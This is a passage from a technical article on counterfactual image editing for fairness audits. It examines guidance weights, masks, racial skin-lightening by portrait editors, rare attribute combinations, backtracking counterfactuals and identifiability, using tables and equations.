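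A further experiment shows how unnatural the amplified images were. Xia and colleagues trained new predictors of sex using only sex-changed X-rays and tested them on real ones. Images from the original second round gave a score of 79.6, and images from the corrected one gave 90.0. Images from the model without a second round gave 82.2, even though their change of sex was much less visible. The original second round had made sex almost perfectly readable to one predictor, but had made the images less useful for training another to recognize sex in real patients.

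The correction can hold an attribute steady only if there is a predictor for it. Without a predictor for pacemakers, for example, nothing in the new target would prevent a change of sex from also altering a pacemaker.

### One guidance weight for every attribute

Diffusion models can do without attribute predictors, but they too tend to ignore the requested attributes, and the usual remedy also causes amplification. It is called classifier-free guidance. During training, the attribute list is sometimes replaced by a blank, $\varnothing$, so that the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During the edit, the network makes both predictions and the method extrapolates from one through the other:

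$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \tilde{c}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

The new attribute list is $\tilde{c}$, and $\omega$ is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Larger weights favour pictures in which the attributes are easier to recognise, roughly as if one had sampled from

$$p(x_t)\,p(\tilde{c} \mid x_t)^{\omega}.$$

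But $\tilde{c}$ contains the whole list. If the engineer's list is "woman, smiling, young" and only "woman" is new, the guidance exaggerates the smile and the youth as well as the sex.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured this on CelebA-HQ in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. When they changed sex and raised the guidance weight from 1 to 3, the predictor's score for sex rose by 7.4 points. Its scores for smiling and youth, which should have stayed the same, rose by 11.6 and 10.4. An auditor who used such edits to test a smile detector could easily mistake the effect of a broader smile for an effect of sex.

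Their solution is to split the list into two groups. The affected group contains the attribute being changed and everything that it influences in the causal graph, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each has its own weight:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + \omega_{\mathrm{aff}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\mathrm{aff}}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big] + \omega_{\mathrm{inv}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\mathrm{inv}}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

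The list $c_{\mathrm{aff}}$ keeps only the affected attributes and blanks out the others, while $c_{\mathrm{inv}}$ does the reverse. The auditor can then strengthen the change of sex while barely changing the smile, without retraining the model. This requires a third prediction at every step.

The chest X-rays again provide the clearest test. These are the predictors' scores after a change of sex:

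| Guidance | Sex | Race | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\omega = 1$) | 92.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 |
| Standard ($\omega = 3$) | 99.9 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| Factored ($\omega_{\mathrm{aff}} = 3$, $\omega_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1.2$) | 100.0 | 74.5 | 89.4 |

Xia and colleagues summarise the result as an off-target change of +0.6 points for factored guidance, against +10.7 for standard guidance and +9.0 for the autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. The first two figures cover only effusion. Race changed by −1.1 points with factored guidance and by +17.3 with standard guidance, so including it would widen the gap between the two guidance methods.

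The comparison between the two kinds of guidance is convincing because both use the same trained model and starting point. The comparison with the autoencoder is much weaker because all the changes are measured against the diffusion model's unguided edits, in which effusion was harder to detect (88.8) than in real X-rays (93.8). The autoencoder's +9.0 equals the difference between this 88.8 and the 97.8 in the 2024 experiment. In that experiment, which used real X-rays as the baseline, the autoencoder's amplification was only 3.6 points, and the corrected training had already reduced it to 0.3.

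The low starting point also means that factored guidance does not restore what the unguided edit loses. The predictor of race scored 86.4 on real X-rays but 74.5 after the factored edit. The samples may differ, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the edit blurred the signs of race. Blurring is also a fault in an audit, since a classifier might miss a disease in the edited image simply because the disease has become fainter.

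Factored guidance also requires the user to know which attributes belong in which group, which requires a causal graph. Its derivation assumes that the two groups are independent once the noisy image $x_t$ is known. In the tests, Xia and colleagues treated all the attributes they edited as independent. Being male and being young have a correlation of −0.33 in CelebA-HQ, but they attributed this to how the dataset was collected. The tests therefore included no edit that should change a second attribute, as ageing should turn hair grey.

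The weights are chosen by trial and error, and the results are sensitive to them. Xia and colleagues changed the age of faces with $\omega_{\mathrm{aff}}$ set to 2.5. The score for sex fell by 9.8 points when $\omega_{\mathrm{inv}}$ was 1 and rose by 4.0 points when it was 2.5. Setting $\omega_{\mathrm{inv}}$ to about 1.5 kept the score almost constant, but another dataset or attribute may need a different value.

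### Holding a summary of the face fixed

Guidance determines how strongly the model steers the image towards the new attributes. To help keep the person the same, Rasal and colleagues also give the model their second code, the fixed summary of the portrait. They call inferring this code semantic abduction, because the code is meant to capture high-level content, such as the structure of a face.

The code improves the likeness but weakens the edit. At a guidance weight of 2, it reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.171 to 0.096 for edits of glasses, and from 0.139 to 0.066 for edits of smiles. A classifier's success score for the requested change fell from 99.1 out of 100 to 96.9 for glasses and 94.9 for smiles. An auditor might well accept this trade-off, but weaker edits make the audited classifier look fairer.

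Even with the code, changing a smile in early experiments sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues then added sex, lipstick, baldness and hats to the model's input attributes and kept these at their actual values. This only works for side effects that someone has noticed and that the dataset has labels for.

They also tried adjusting the blank input $\varnothing$ separately for each photograph and each step. The noise inference has already produced a series of intermediate images on its way from the photograph to the noise. The adjustment keeps the guided edit close to that series on the way back:

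$$\varnothing_t \leftarrow \varnothing_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\varnothing_t}\,\lVert x_{t-1} - x_{t-1}^{\omega} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the earlier image, $x_{t-1}^{\omega}$ is the guided one, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Backgrounds, hairstyles, skin colour and facial structure survived better. For the examples they show, however, they tuned $\eta$ separately for each photograph, which would be impractical in an audit with thousands of pictures.

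### Redrawing only part of the picture

A mask gives a firmer guarantee because the model redraws only the pixels inside a chosen region and leaves the rest unchanged. Joo and Kärkkäinen confined their edits to facial skin this way, and *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) uses automatic masks to limit changes to the regions that matter for the attribute.

Tan and colleagues build the mask from the edit itself:

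1. Edit the photograph twice with a diffusion model, once with strong guidance and once with weak guidance.
2. Mark the pixels on which the two results differ by more than a threshold.
3. Keep only the marked pixels in regions that a causal graph, which an algorithm has estimated from CelebA's labels, links to the attribute.
4. Redraw those pixels and copy the rest from the original.

This would reliably preserve the engineer's building site and probably his tie. But the identity constraint covers whatever the attribute does not cause, and a mask only preserves the pixels outside it, so it can preserve too little or too much. Inside the mask, the model may change the engineer's expression while it redraws his jaw. Outside it, features that should change stay the same. If the mask covers his jaw but misses part of his beard, the result is a woman with a partial beard. If the auditor makes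 him older and the mask covers only his skin, he gets an old face under young hair.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) illustrates this with edits to age and sex that should also affect beards and baldness. It adds a small trainable network to a text-to-image model and uses a causal model to update the attributes. Each attribute has its own token, a unit of the model's text input, and the model's attention shows where in the picture each token has an effect. An optional step adjusts this attention only for the affected attributes, such as age, beard and baldness. The edited region can then include the effects of the change, if the causal graph contains them.

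A more basic problem with the mask that Tan and colleagues use is that it allows edits in the regions of attributes that the graph lists as direct causes of the target. In a counterfactual, the effects of the altered attribute should change, while its causes stay the same. The estimated graph also contains an arrow from grey hair to youth, which is backwards, because ageing turns hair grey. Tan and colleagues describe the method as causally constrained editing rather than formal counterfactual inference. Its low count of changed attributes is therefore hard to interpret, because a valid edit might have changed some of the attributes that it left alone.

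### Editors that preserve some people better than others

The errors described so far are averages over everyone in a dataset, but for a fairness test it also matters whom they affect. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three editors that follow written instructions: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The study used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, which gave 5,040 edited pictures in total. Ten instructions asked for an occupation, such as a chief executive or a cleaner, and ten for a sign of vulnerability, such as a wheelchair. None of the 20 mentioned race, ethnicity, skin tone or gender.

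Two vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) compared each result with its original on five-point scales. They found lighter skin in 62 to 71 percent of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people. The share of pictures in which the person's race seemed at least ambiguous after the edit varied even more:

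| Person in the portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

All three editors changed the apparent race of White people least. This fits a general drift towards a lighter or more White appearance, which would hardly show in someone who already looks White. The ranking of the other groups is less certain because each row is based on only 12 portraits.

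The amount of lightening is also uncertain. Thirty people rated a sample of the pictures, and their skin-tone scores also differed significantly by race. But on a scale where 3 means no change, their scores for the unmodified instructions averaged about 3.2 for each editor, while the models' scores for the same pictures averaged 3.46 to 3.64. People's ratings thus showed roughly a third as much lightening as the models' ratings. Their average scores for change of race were close to the models' scores.

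Seo and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with a more detailed prompt. A vision-language model described each person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features, and they put this description before the editing instruction. The description avoided racial labels and used phrases such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones". With FLUX.2-dev, the reported score for change of race fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

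These reductions cannot all be averages over the full sample. The scale starts at 1 and FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 before the change, so its average could fall by at most 0.62, but the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. They may come from a selection of badly altered pictures, or there may be an error. The human raters also saw less drift with the longer prompts, so the prompts probably did reduce drift, even if the reported amounts are wrong. With the longer prompts, the score for carrying out the requested edit also fell by 0.43 points on average.

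None of these instructions asked for a change of sex, so the experiment does not show whether, or how much, an editor lightens a Black man's skin when it turns him into a woman. If it does, an audit that changes sex would also change skin tone for some people and not for others. The effect could be considerable. When Dash and colleagues added pale skin to a change of hair colour, many more faces switched to "attractive" in the classifier they tested.

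Suppose a program scores portraits for professional appearance. It gives women 5 points fewer than men, and it adds 5 points when skin is lighter by the amount the editor typically lightens it. Turning a White man into a woman lowers his score by 5 points. Turning a Black man into a woman leaves his score unchanged, because the editor also lightens his skin, which adds back the 5 points. The auditor would conclude that the program penalises only White women. If she turned women into men instead, White women would gain 5 points and Black women would gain 10, again because of the lighter skin, and the program would seem to penalise Black women twice as much as White women.

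Averaging the two directions gives the correct 5 points for both groups, as long as the editor lightens skin equally in each. The flip rate ignores direction, so the effect of the lightening doesn't cancel out. An auditor who compares flip rates between races therefore needs to know how well the editor preserved each race's portraits. If it preserved one race's portraits worse than another's, a difference in flip rates may come from the editor instead of the classifier.

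## What happens when an edit has no counterpart in the training data?

An edit that changes one attribute and keeps the others may require a kind of image that rarely or never occurs in the training data, so the generative model has few or no examples to learn from.

Two faults can result. The edited picture may be unlike any real photograph, for example because the jaw is smeared or because strong guidance has pushed the picture away from the training data. Or the picture may look real but show a combination of attributes that is rare or absent in the data, such as a man with waist-length hair. Either fault can occur without the other. A generator can smear a portrait of a short-haired man even though the data contain many short-haired men, and a man with waist-length hair can appear in a real, undistorted photograph. A better generator may fix the smearing, but a classifier trained on almost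 no long-haired men may still produce strange outputs for them.

### Ten thousand faces

Suppose that a generator and a smile detector learn from the same 10,000 photographs:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Men | 100 | 4,900 |

An auditor takes a woman with long hair and changes only her sex. The result is a man with long hair, and the data contain only 100 such men, or 1 percent of the total.

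Long-haired men make up roughly 1 percent of the training pictures, so drawing them badly adds little to the generator's loss. Because 97.6 percent of people with long hair are women, the generator may also learn to give anyone with long hair a woman's jaw. When it has to draw a long-haired man, it may shorten the hair, which violates the identity constraint, or keep the soft jaw, which leaves the edit incomplete.

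The smile detector has the same gap in its training. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time for each of the three larger groups, but only 70 percent of the time for long-haired men. Its overall accuracy is still 94.75 percent, too high to reveal the weakness. If its mistakes on the original and edited pictures are independent, its answer changes for 32 percent of the long-haired women whom the auditor turns into men, but for only 9.5 percent of the short-haired women. In practice the two pictures are so alike that many mistakes would coincide, and both figures would be lower. The detector is equally accurate for women and for short-haired men, even though the 32 percent looks like strong evidence of bias by sex.

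How to interpret the flips depends on the detector's accuracy on the 100 real long-haired men. If it is right about only 70 of them, the problem is real and will affect long-haired men who use the system, but it comes from scarce data rather than a general difference in how the detector treats men and women. If it is right about 95, the flips come from flaws in the edited pictures. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 70 percent from 95.

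More edits can help separate the effect of sex from the effect of the rare combination. Lengthening the hair of short-haired men also produces long-haired men, but doesn't change anyone's sex. If the detector's output changes in 32 percent of these cases too, sex is not the explanation.

In most real audits, the generator and the classifier are trained on different collections, so an edit can produce an image that is common in one collection and rare in the other. A gap in a collection also may not reflect the wider population. Light-skinned women with short hair are almost absent from the parliamentary portraits, but any deployed system will process images of thousands of them. An auditor who avoids every rare combination may therefore miss people whom the classifier treats badly.

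### Overlap and resampling

Statisticians call the condition at stake here overlap. Write $W$ for everything that the edit keeps fixed. To change the protected attribute from $a$ to $a'$, one needs

$$P(A = a' \mid W = w) > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that occurs with } A = a.$$

In the example, the probability of being a man given long hair is 100 out of 4,100, or 2.4 percent. The condition barely holds, and it would fail without the 100 men.

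A common way to break a correlation is to resample the data, drawing some examples more often and others less often. To make sex and hair length independent in the 10,000 faces, while keeping half of them female and 41 percent long-haired, the resampled set must contain 2,050 long-haired people and 2,950 short-haired people of each sex. Each long-haired man then appears about 20 times, and hair length no longer predicts sex. This would be impossible if the data had no long-haired men. Even after resampling, the generator has only 100 different long-haired men to learn from, so if many of them are rock musicians, it may put long-haired men on a stage.

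Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, tested resampling on handwritten digits to which they had added colour. In one dataset, the colour had nothing to do with the digit. In another, each digit had its own narrow range of colours, so most combinations practically never occurred. They also made a version of this second dataset in which 1 percent of the digits received a random colour. They trained three autoencoders on each dataset and used them to change the digit while keeping the colour. The table shows how far the colour drifted, as a percentage of the whole colour scale:

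| Training data | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Colour independent of digit | 1.3–1.5 | not needed |
| Most combinations missing | 10.4–14.2 | 6.4–7.5 |
| Same, but 1 percent random colours | 2.7–8.5 | 2.2–3.1 |

Resampling helped somewhat even when combinations were missing, probably because neighbouring digits share a few colours. But the drift was still about five times as large as with independent colours. When 1 percent of the digits had random colours, resampling reduced the drift to about twice the level with independent colours, or less. A few exceptions can therefore make a large difference, but 1 percent may not be enough for faces, which have many more details to get right than coloured digits.

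Monteiro and colleagues also show that training on correlated data makes an attribute predictor less accurate. On a test set with independent colours, a predictor trained on independent colours recognised 99.2 percent of the digits. One trained on the correlated data with 1 percent exceptions recognised only 90.7 percent, and resampling raised this to 96.7 percent. An auditor who uses such a predictor to check that an edit has worked will therefore get the least reliable results for the same rare combinations that the generator handles poorly.

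### Changing the causes as well

If an edit leads to a combination that hardly ever occurs, one option is to change the causes of the edited variable too, which is known as backtracking. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bus that brakes suddenly, so that a passenger called Tom falls and injures another called Jerry. To work out what would have happened if Tom had not fallen, the usual method keeps the sudden braking and has Tom stand still, which hardly anyone manages. It is more natural to suppose that the bus slowed down gradually.

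Hao and colleagues want as little backtracking as possible. Let $j$ run over the altered variable $A$ and all its direct and indirect causes, and write $v_j$ for the actual values and $v_j^*$ for the new ones. Their method looks for the new values that solve

$$\min_{v^*} \sum_j |v_j^* - v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A = a^*, \quad \epsilon < F(v_j^* \mid \mathbf{pa}_j^*) < 1 - \epsilon \;\text{ for every } j.$$

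Here $a^*$ is the requested value, and $F(v_j^* \mid \mathbf{pa}_j^*)$ is the share of cases with the same direct causes in which the variable is no larger than $v_j^*$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a value counts as unnatural when it is among the lowest or highest 0.1 percent of values given its direct causes. If changing $A$ alone gives a natural result, the method changes nothing else upstream. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the causes that gives a natural result, then recomputes everything that depends on them, using the noise it inferred from the actual case.

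They tested this on the digits of Pawlowski and colleagues. Thickness affects brightness in these digits, so a request for a different brightness may require a different thickness. The table shows the average errors for about 10,000 such requests with $\epsilon = 0.001$. An attribute predictor measured the thickness and brightness of each finished picture, and the error is the distance between these measurements and the values the method gave the generator.

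| Type of request | Number | Thickness error, direct | Thickness error, backtracking | Brightness error, direct | Brightness error, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural without backtracking | 5,865 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Natural only with backtracking | 3,159 | 0.460 | 0.171 | 8.95 | 4.49 |
| No natural solution | 975 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 14.3 | 14.1 |

Where direct edits already gave natural values, the two methods performed alike. In the second group, backtracking cut the thickness error by 63 percent and the brightness error by half. The averages that Hao and colleagues emphasise cover different sets of requests. The thickness error is 0.283 for direct edits and 0.164 for backtracking, but only the backtracking figure leaves out the 975 requests without a solution. When both methods are compared on the same 9,024 requests, the error for direct edits is 0.264, so backtracking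 reduces it by 38 percent instead of 42.

In one of their digits, a direct edit changed the thickness of the strokes when it should have changed only the brightness. The strokes had a thickness of 4.7 and a brightness of 252, and the requested brightness was 82. The generator was instructed to keep the thickness at 4.7, but it made the strokes thinner, as one would expect in a faint digit, and the predictor measured 2.6 in the finished picture. Backtracking deliberately lowered the thickness to 1.4, and the predictor measured 1.8. Only backtracking recorded that the thickness had changed. A generator that shortens a long-haired man's hair without recording the change makes the same kind of mistake as the direct edit.

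The error measures only whether the generator followed its instructions, and backtracking gives it easier instructions. The lower error therefore does not mean that backtracking gives a better answer to the original request. A thin, faint digit does not show how a classifier responds to a thick, faint one.

Strong correlations make direct edits less accurate. Hao and colleagues also used computer-drawn pictures of a teapot in which pairs of properties, such as its depth and horizontal position, are correlated. With weak correlations, the error in depth was 0.025 for direct edits and 0.024 with backtracking. The errors rose to 0.100 and 0.058 with strong correlations, which leave many combinations out of the data.

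### Changing the noise instead

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, go further and never override an equation. In their version, every difference between the actual and the counterfactual case has to come from the noise. Their example has three variables:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z.$$

Suppose that $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, so the noise values are 1, 1 and $-1$. What would $Z$ have been if $Y$ had been 3?

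| How $Y$ becomes 3 | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Override the equation for $Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| Change only $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| Change only $U_X$ | 2 | 4 |
| Change both by the same amount | 1.5 | 3.5 |

There are infinitely many other answers in between. To weigh them, the user must supply a distribution $P_B(u^* \mid u)$ for how plausible each new set of noise values $u^*$ is, given the actual values $u$. If smaller squared changes are more plausible and all the noise terms are weighted equally, the most plausible answer is 3.5. The method of Hao and colleagues gives 3 if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, because a $Y$ of 3 is unusual but not extreme when $X$ is 1. With a much stricter $\epsilon$ of 0.05, it would raise $X$ to about 1.36 and give about 3.36.

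A version from November 2026 deals with cases in which the facts do not determine the noise. If $X = U^2$ and $X$ is 4, for example, $U$ may be 2 or $-2$. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, begin with the whole distribution $\mu$ of noise values that fit the facts. They then look for the closest distribution $q$ that makes the counterfactual condition true under the unchanged equations:

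$$q^{\star} = \arg\min_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})} W_2^2(\mu, q), \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{u : A(u) = a^*\}.$$

$W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance the noise values can move to turn $\mu$ into $q$. Moving them this way is called optimal transport, and here it sends each possible noise value to the nearest one in $\mathcal{M}$. A stricter variant also requires the noise terms to remain independent of each other, which can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, the stricter variant gives one outcome, while the simple version gives two equally likely ones.

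Liu and colleagues also checked whether the outcomes of ordinary interventions could have come from the original equations. In three artificial models, 100 percent, 88.08 percent and 0 percent of the outcomes could have. So an intervention can produce anything from an ordinary case to one that the system could never reach by itself. Their method assumes a known causal model, and they tested it only on artificial data, so their setting is very different from portrait editing.

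An edit can also satisfy the equations but land where data are scarce. Long-haired men exist, so some setting of the noise produces them, but a generator may still have too few examples. The distance in these methods measures how far the noise has moved from its actual value, not how common the new value is. Only the threshold $\epsilon$ of Hao and colleagues directly addresses how common it is.

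Full backtracking can also change more than it needs to. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, applied it to CelebA with image generators. They sampled five answers to what a person would have looked like as a man and got five different faces, all similar to the original. For an audit, this loosens the identity constraint, because the noise that represents the individual may also change. Another version of their method returns only the most plausible answer. de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the user choose which noise terms may change and hold the others at their actual values, so an auditor could keep the terms that represent the face fixed.

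### Why backtracking seldom helps with sex or race

In most causal graphs for fairness, nothing causes sex or race. Kladny and colleagues point out that backtracking and intervention give the same result for such a variable, because there is nothing upstream to change. Backtracking therefore still turns the woman with long hair into a man with long hair.

The method of Hao and colleagues can at most discard such cases, and it would not discard them in the 10,000 faces. It checks only the altered variable and its causes. Half of the people are men, so "man" is a natural value for sex, and the method would not check hair length because it is not a cause of sex. Their theory also assumes independent noise terms, so two attributes without a causal link should not be correlated. Sex and hair length are correlated in the data, so a graph that leaves them unconnected is wrong.

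If the auditor draws an arrow from sex to hair length, the hair changes in the ordinary prediction step, without any backtracking. Assuming the women with the longest hair would also have had the longest hair as men, 100 of the 4,000 long-haired women keep long hair and the other 3,900 get short hair. The counterfactual men now have the same mix of hairstyles as the real ones, and the rare group no longer receives 4,000 edits. But this is no longer the body-only edit, and it is valid only for an auditor who accepts that sex affects hair length.

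When an edit changes a woman into a man, shortening her hair merely because the data contain few long-haired men would be worse than leaving it long. Suppose a classifier responds only to hair length. Its answer stays the same if the edit changes only her sex. If the edit also shortens her hair, the answer changes, and the auditor may wrongly report a reaction to sex. The shorter hair makes the picture more realistic, but the audit is then testing sex and hair length together.

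The opposite problem arises when an auditor changes something that sex does cause. Kladny and colleagues used a graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness, and tried to add a beard to a picture of an elderly woman. Their method changed her gender, which also increased her baldness. If a classifier then changed its answer, the cause might be the change in gender or baldness rather than the beard. They could also produce a bearded woman by replacing the learned equation for beards with one in which women usually have them.

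The correct result of an edit may be a picture unlike any in the training data. CausalGAN, which generates images under an intervention, produced the women with moustaches that Dash and colleagues mention. Selecting CelebA photographs with moustaches yields men, but giving everyone a moustache without changing their sex must also yield many women. These pictures are needed to test whether a classifier reacts to the moustache itself, though it remains uncertain how well a generator can draw them without examples.

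Backtracking is more useful for asking what else would have had to be different for a person to get another decision, with the protected attribute held fixed. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) takes this approach, using the example of an employer who hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. A rejected minority applicant could have got the job only by being qualified, whereas a majority applicant gets it either way. The comparison reveals the unfairness without imagining anyone as a member of another race, so it avoids the objection that no such switch exists.

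But it does not tell the applicant what would have happened if she had belonged to the majority, and it can find unfairness that no classifier could remove. In one simulation by Bynum and colleagues, applicants' qualifications differed between age groups from the start. None of the models they tested met their criterion of equal opportunity, and they note that even random decisions would fail it. The criterion compares the qualifications that go with each decision, and random selection does not change the difference between the groups. To meet it, an employer would have to address the cause of the difference, or decide that the difference is acceptable and leave that qualification out of the comparison.

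### Recognising unsupported edits and leaving them out

The simplest precaution is to count how many training examples have the combination of attributes that changing a person's sex would produce, and to leave out the edit if there are too few. This works for two attributes but not for many. CelebA's attributes have more than a trillion possible combinations, almost all of which are missing from its photographs, so the auditor has to decide which combinations matter.

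An alternative is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from what the edit will keep, such as the hair, clothes and background. If it assigns a probability close to 100 percent that the person is a woman, few men share those features. For the long-haired women, that probability would be 97.6 percent. Neither precaution detects a smeared jaw. That requires examining the finished picture, for instance by using a neural network's internal features to measure its distance from the nearest real photographs.

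After its search, the method of Hao and colleagues reports that there is no solution if any value is still beyond the threshold. In the test with digits, this rule identified bad edits quite well. It rejected 975 of 10,000 requests, and these had about three times the errors of the others after backtracking. A stricter threshold rejects more requests, from 794 at an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 to 1,166 at 0.01. But an auditor who does not want the causes to change would also have to reject the 3,159 requests that became natural only through backtracking, for a total of 4,134, or 41 percent.

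de Aguas and Jullum likewise treat a counterfactual as undefined if no permitted change of the noise can bring it about. They prove that permitting more terms to change never makes an answerable question unanswerable, as long as all the earlier changes remain possible. A modeller can therefore avoid many refusals by permitting more changes, but the answers then concern a person who differs from the original in more ways. Their condition also separates only the possible from the impossible. The 100 long-haired men are enough to satisfy it, so an auditor needs a stricter minimum as well.

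Leaving out edits can also distort an audit, because the gaps seldom affect all groups equally. Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 faces requires at least 500 examples of the combination an edit produces. She can edit every photograph of a man to show a woman, since there are 1,000 short-haired and 4,000 long-haired women. She can also edit the 1,000 short-haired women, but she has to leave out the 4,000 long-haired women because there are fewer than 500 long-haired men. Her flip rate would cover every man but only a fifth of the women. If the detector treats long-haired women differently from short-haired ones, the audit could miss it. She should at least report how many edits she left out in each group and, if she can, find more photographs of men with long hair.

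## Can data settle which counterfactual is correct?

A counterfactual question is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. Questions about what a particular person would have been like in another group are often not identifiable. Two causal models can predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment but imply different counterfactuals for every individual.

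### Two models and one coin

Let $A$ be the sex of a person in a portrait, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and let $X$ be 1 if the person smiles. Let $U$ be a fair coin, independent of $A$. Here are two possible models:

$$\text{Model 1:}\quad X = U \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2:}\quad X = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } A = 0 \\ 1 - U & \text{if } A = 1 \end{cases}$$

In both models, half of the women and half of the men smile. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people's sex at random would give the same result. But a man who smiles would also smile as a woman under model 1, and would not under model 2. If the classifier in an audit is a perfect smile detector, which outputs $X$, it is counterfactually fair under model 1, with a flip rate of zero, but under model 2 its answer flips for everyone.

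The auditor can run the detector on both pictures and see its answers, but does not know whether the woman in the edited picture should be smiling. An image generator that learned model 1 would keep the smile and one that learned model 2 would remove it, and both would fit the training photographs equally well.

No experiment can settle which counterfactual is correct, because each person has only one sex at a time. As *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains, nobody can observe the noise under two different interventions at once, so claims about how the two are related are untestable in principle. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that this is a problem for fairness to individuals but not for averages over groups. In the coin example, the average effect of sex on smiling is zero in both models, since under model 2 as many people would gain a smile as lose one.

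The two models are the extremes of a larger family. When cause and effect are both yes-or-no variables, each person follows one of four rules, which *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) lists: $X$ is always 0, always 1, the same as $A$, or the opposite of $A$. In model 1, half the people follow each of the first two rules. In model 2, half follow each of the last two. Mixtures of the models fit the data just as well, so the flip rate could be 30 percent, or anything else. More generally, if $X$ is 1 for a share $p_0$ of one group and $p_1$ of the other, and sex and $X$ have no common causes, then

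$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1).$$

If the two shares are both 50 percent, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If they are 2 and 5 percent, it must lie between 3 and 7 percent, so data are far more informative about rare outcomes.

Most people would choose model 1, because there is no obvious reason why a change of sex should reverse a smile. This is sensible, but the reason comes from outside the data, as does the penalty Kher and colleagues use to favour counterfactuals close to the original. A causal graph with no arrow from sex to smiling would also rule out model 2. A graph with that arrow is usually not enough to settle the choice. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that a causal graph constrains the counterfactuals without determining them, and that determining them also requires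 assumptions about the form of the equations.

Data can still refute a claim of fairness. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), if changing an attribute would never change the output, the output must be statistically independent of the attribute after adjusting for a suitable set of other variables. If the output still depends on the attribute after that adjustment, the claim is false. But independence doesn't prove the claim, because in model 2 smiling is independent of sex even though changing anyone's sex would change whether they smile.

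Some weaker definitions of fairness are fully testable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) examines one that counts only the effect of sex on admission within a department. If there are no hidden common causes, this definition is satisfied exactly when admission is independent of sex in each department. But it compares the overall admission probabilities of men and women who apply to the same department, so a department that admitted people according to model 2 would satisfy it.

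### When a person's rank gives the answer

The coin example matters for generative models of causal mechanisms because they learn by fitting observed data. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that the problem also affects continuous quantities. In its example, values in one group are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and values in the other between 0 and 1. One model moves a person to the second group by adding 1 to the value, and another does it by removing the minus sign. Both reproduce the data exactly, but for someone at −0.9, the first model gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9.

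The first model preserves ranks, so a person near the bottom of one group lands near the bottom of the other. The second reverses them. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the counterfactual is unique if one may assume that ranks never reverse. More exactly, the outcome must be a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing distribution function, and its equation must be smooth and either increase with the noise in every group or decrease with it in every group. They also assume that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. The counterfactual is then the value with the same rank in the other group:

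$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big),$$

where $F_a(x)$ is the share of group $a$ with a value of $x$ or less.

In the screening test, this would spare the auditor from assuming that men gain four points. Suppose men's scores average 14 and women's average 10, with the same spread around each average. A man with 17 points has the same rank among men as a woman with 13 has among women, so his counterfactual score is 13. The auditor can get the four-point difference from the data but cannot confirm that ranks stay the same, because a model that reverses them fits both lists of scores equally well.

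### Why faces have no single rank

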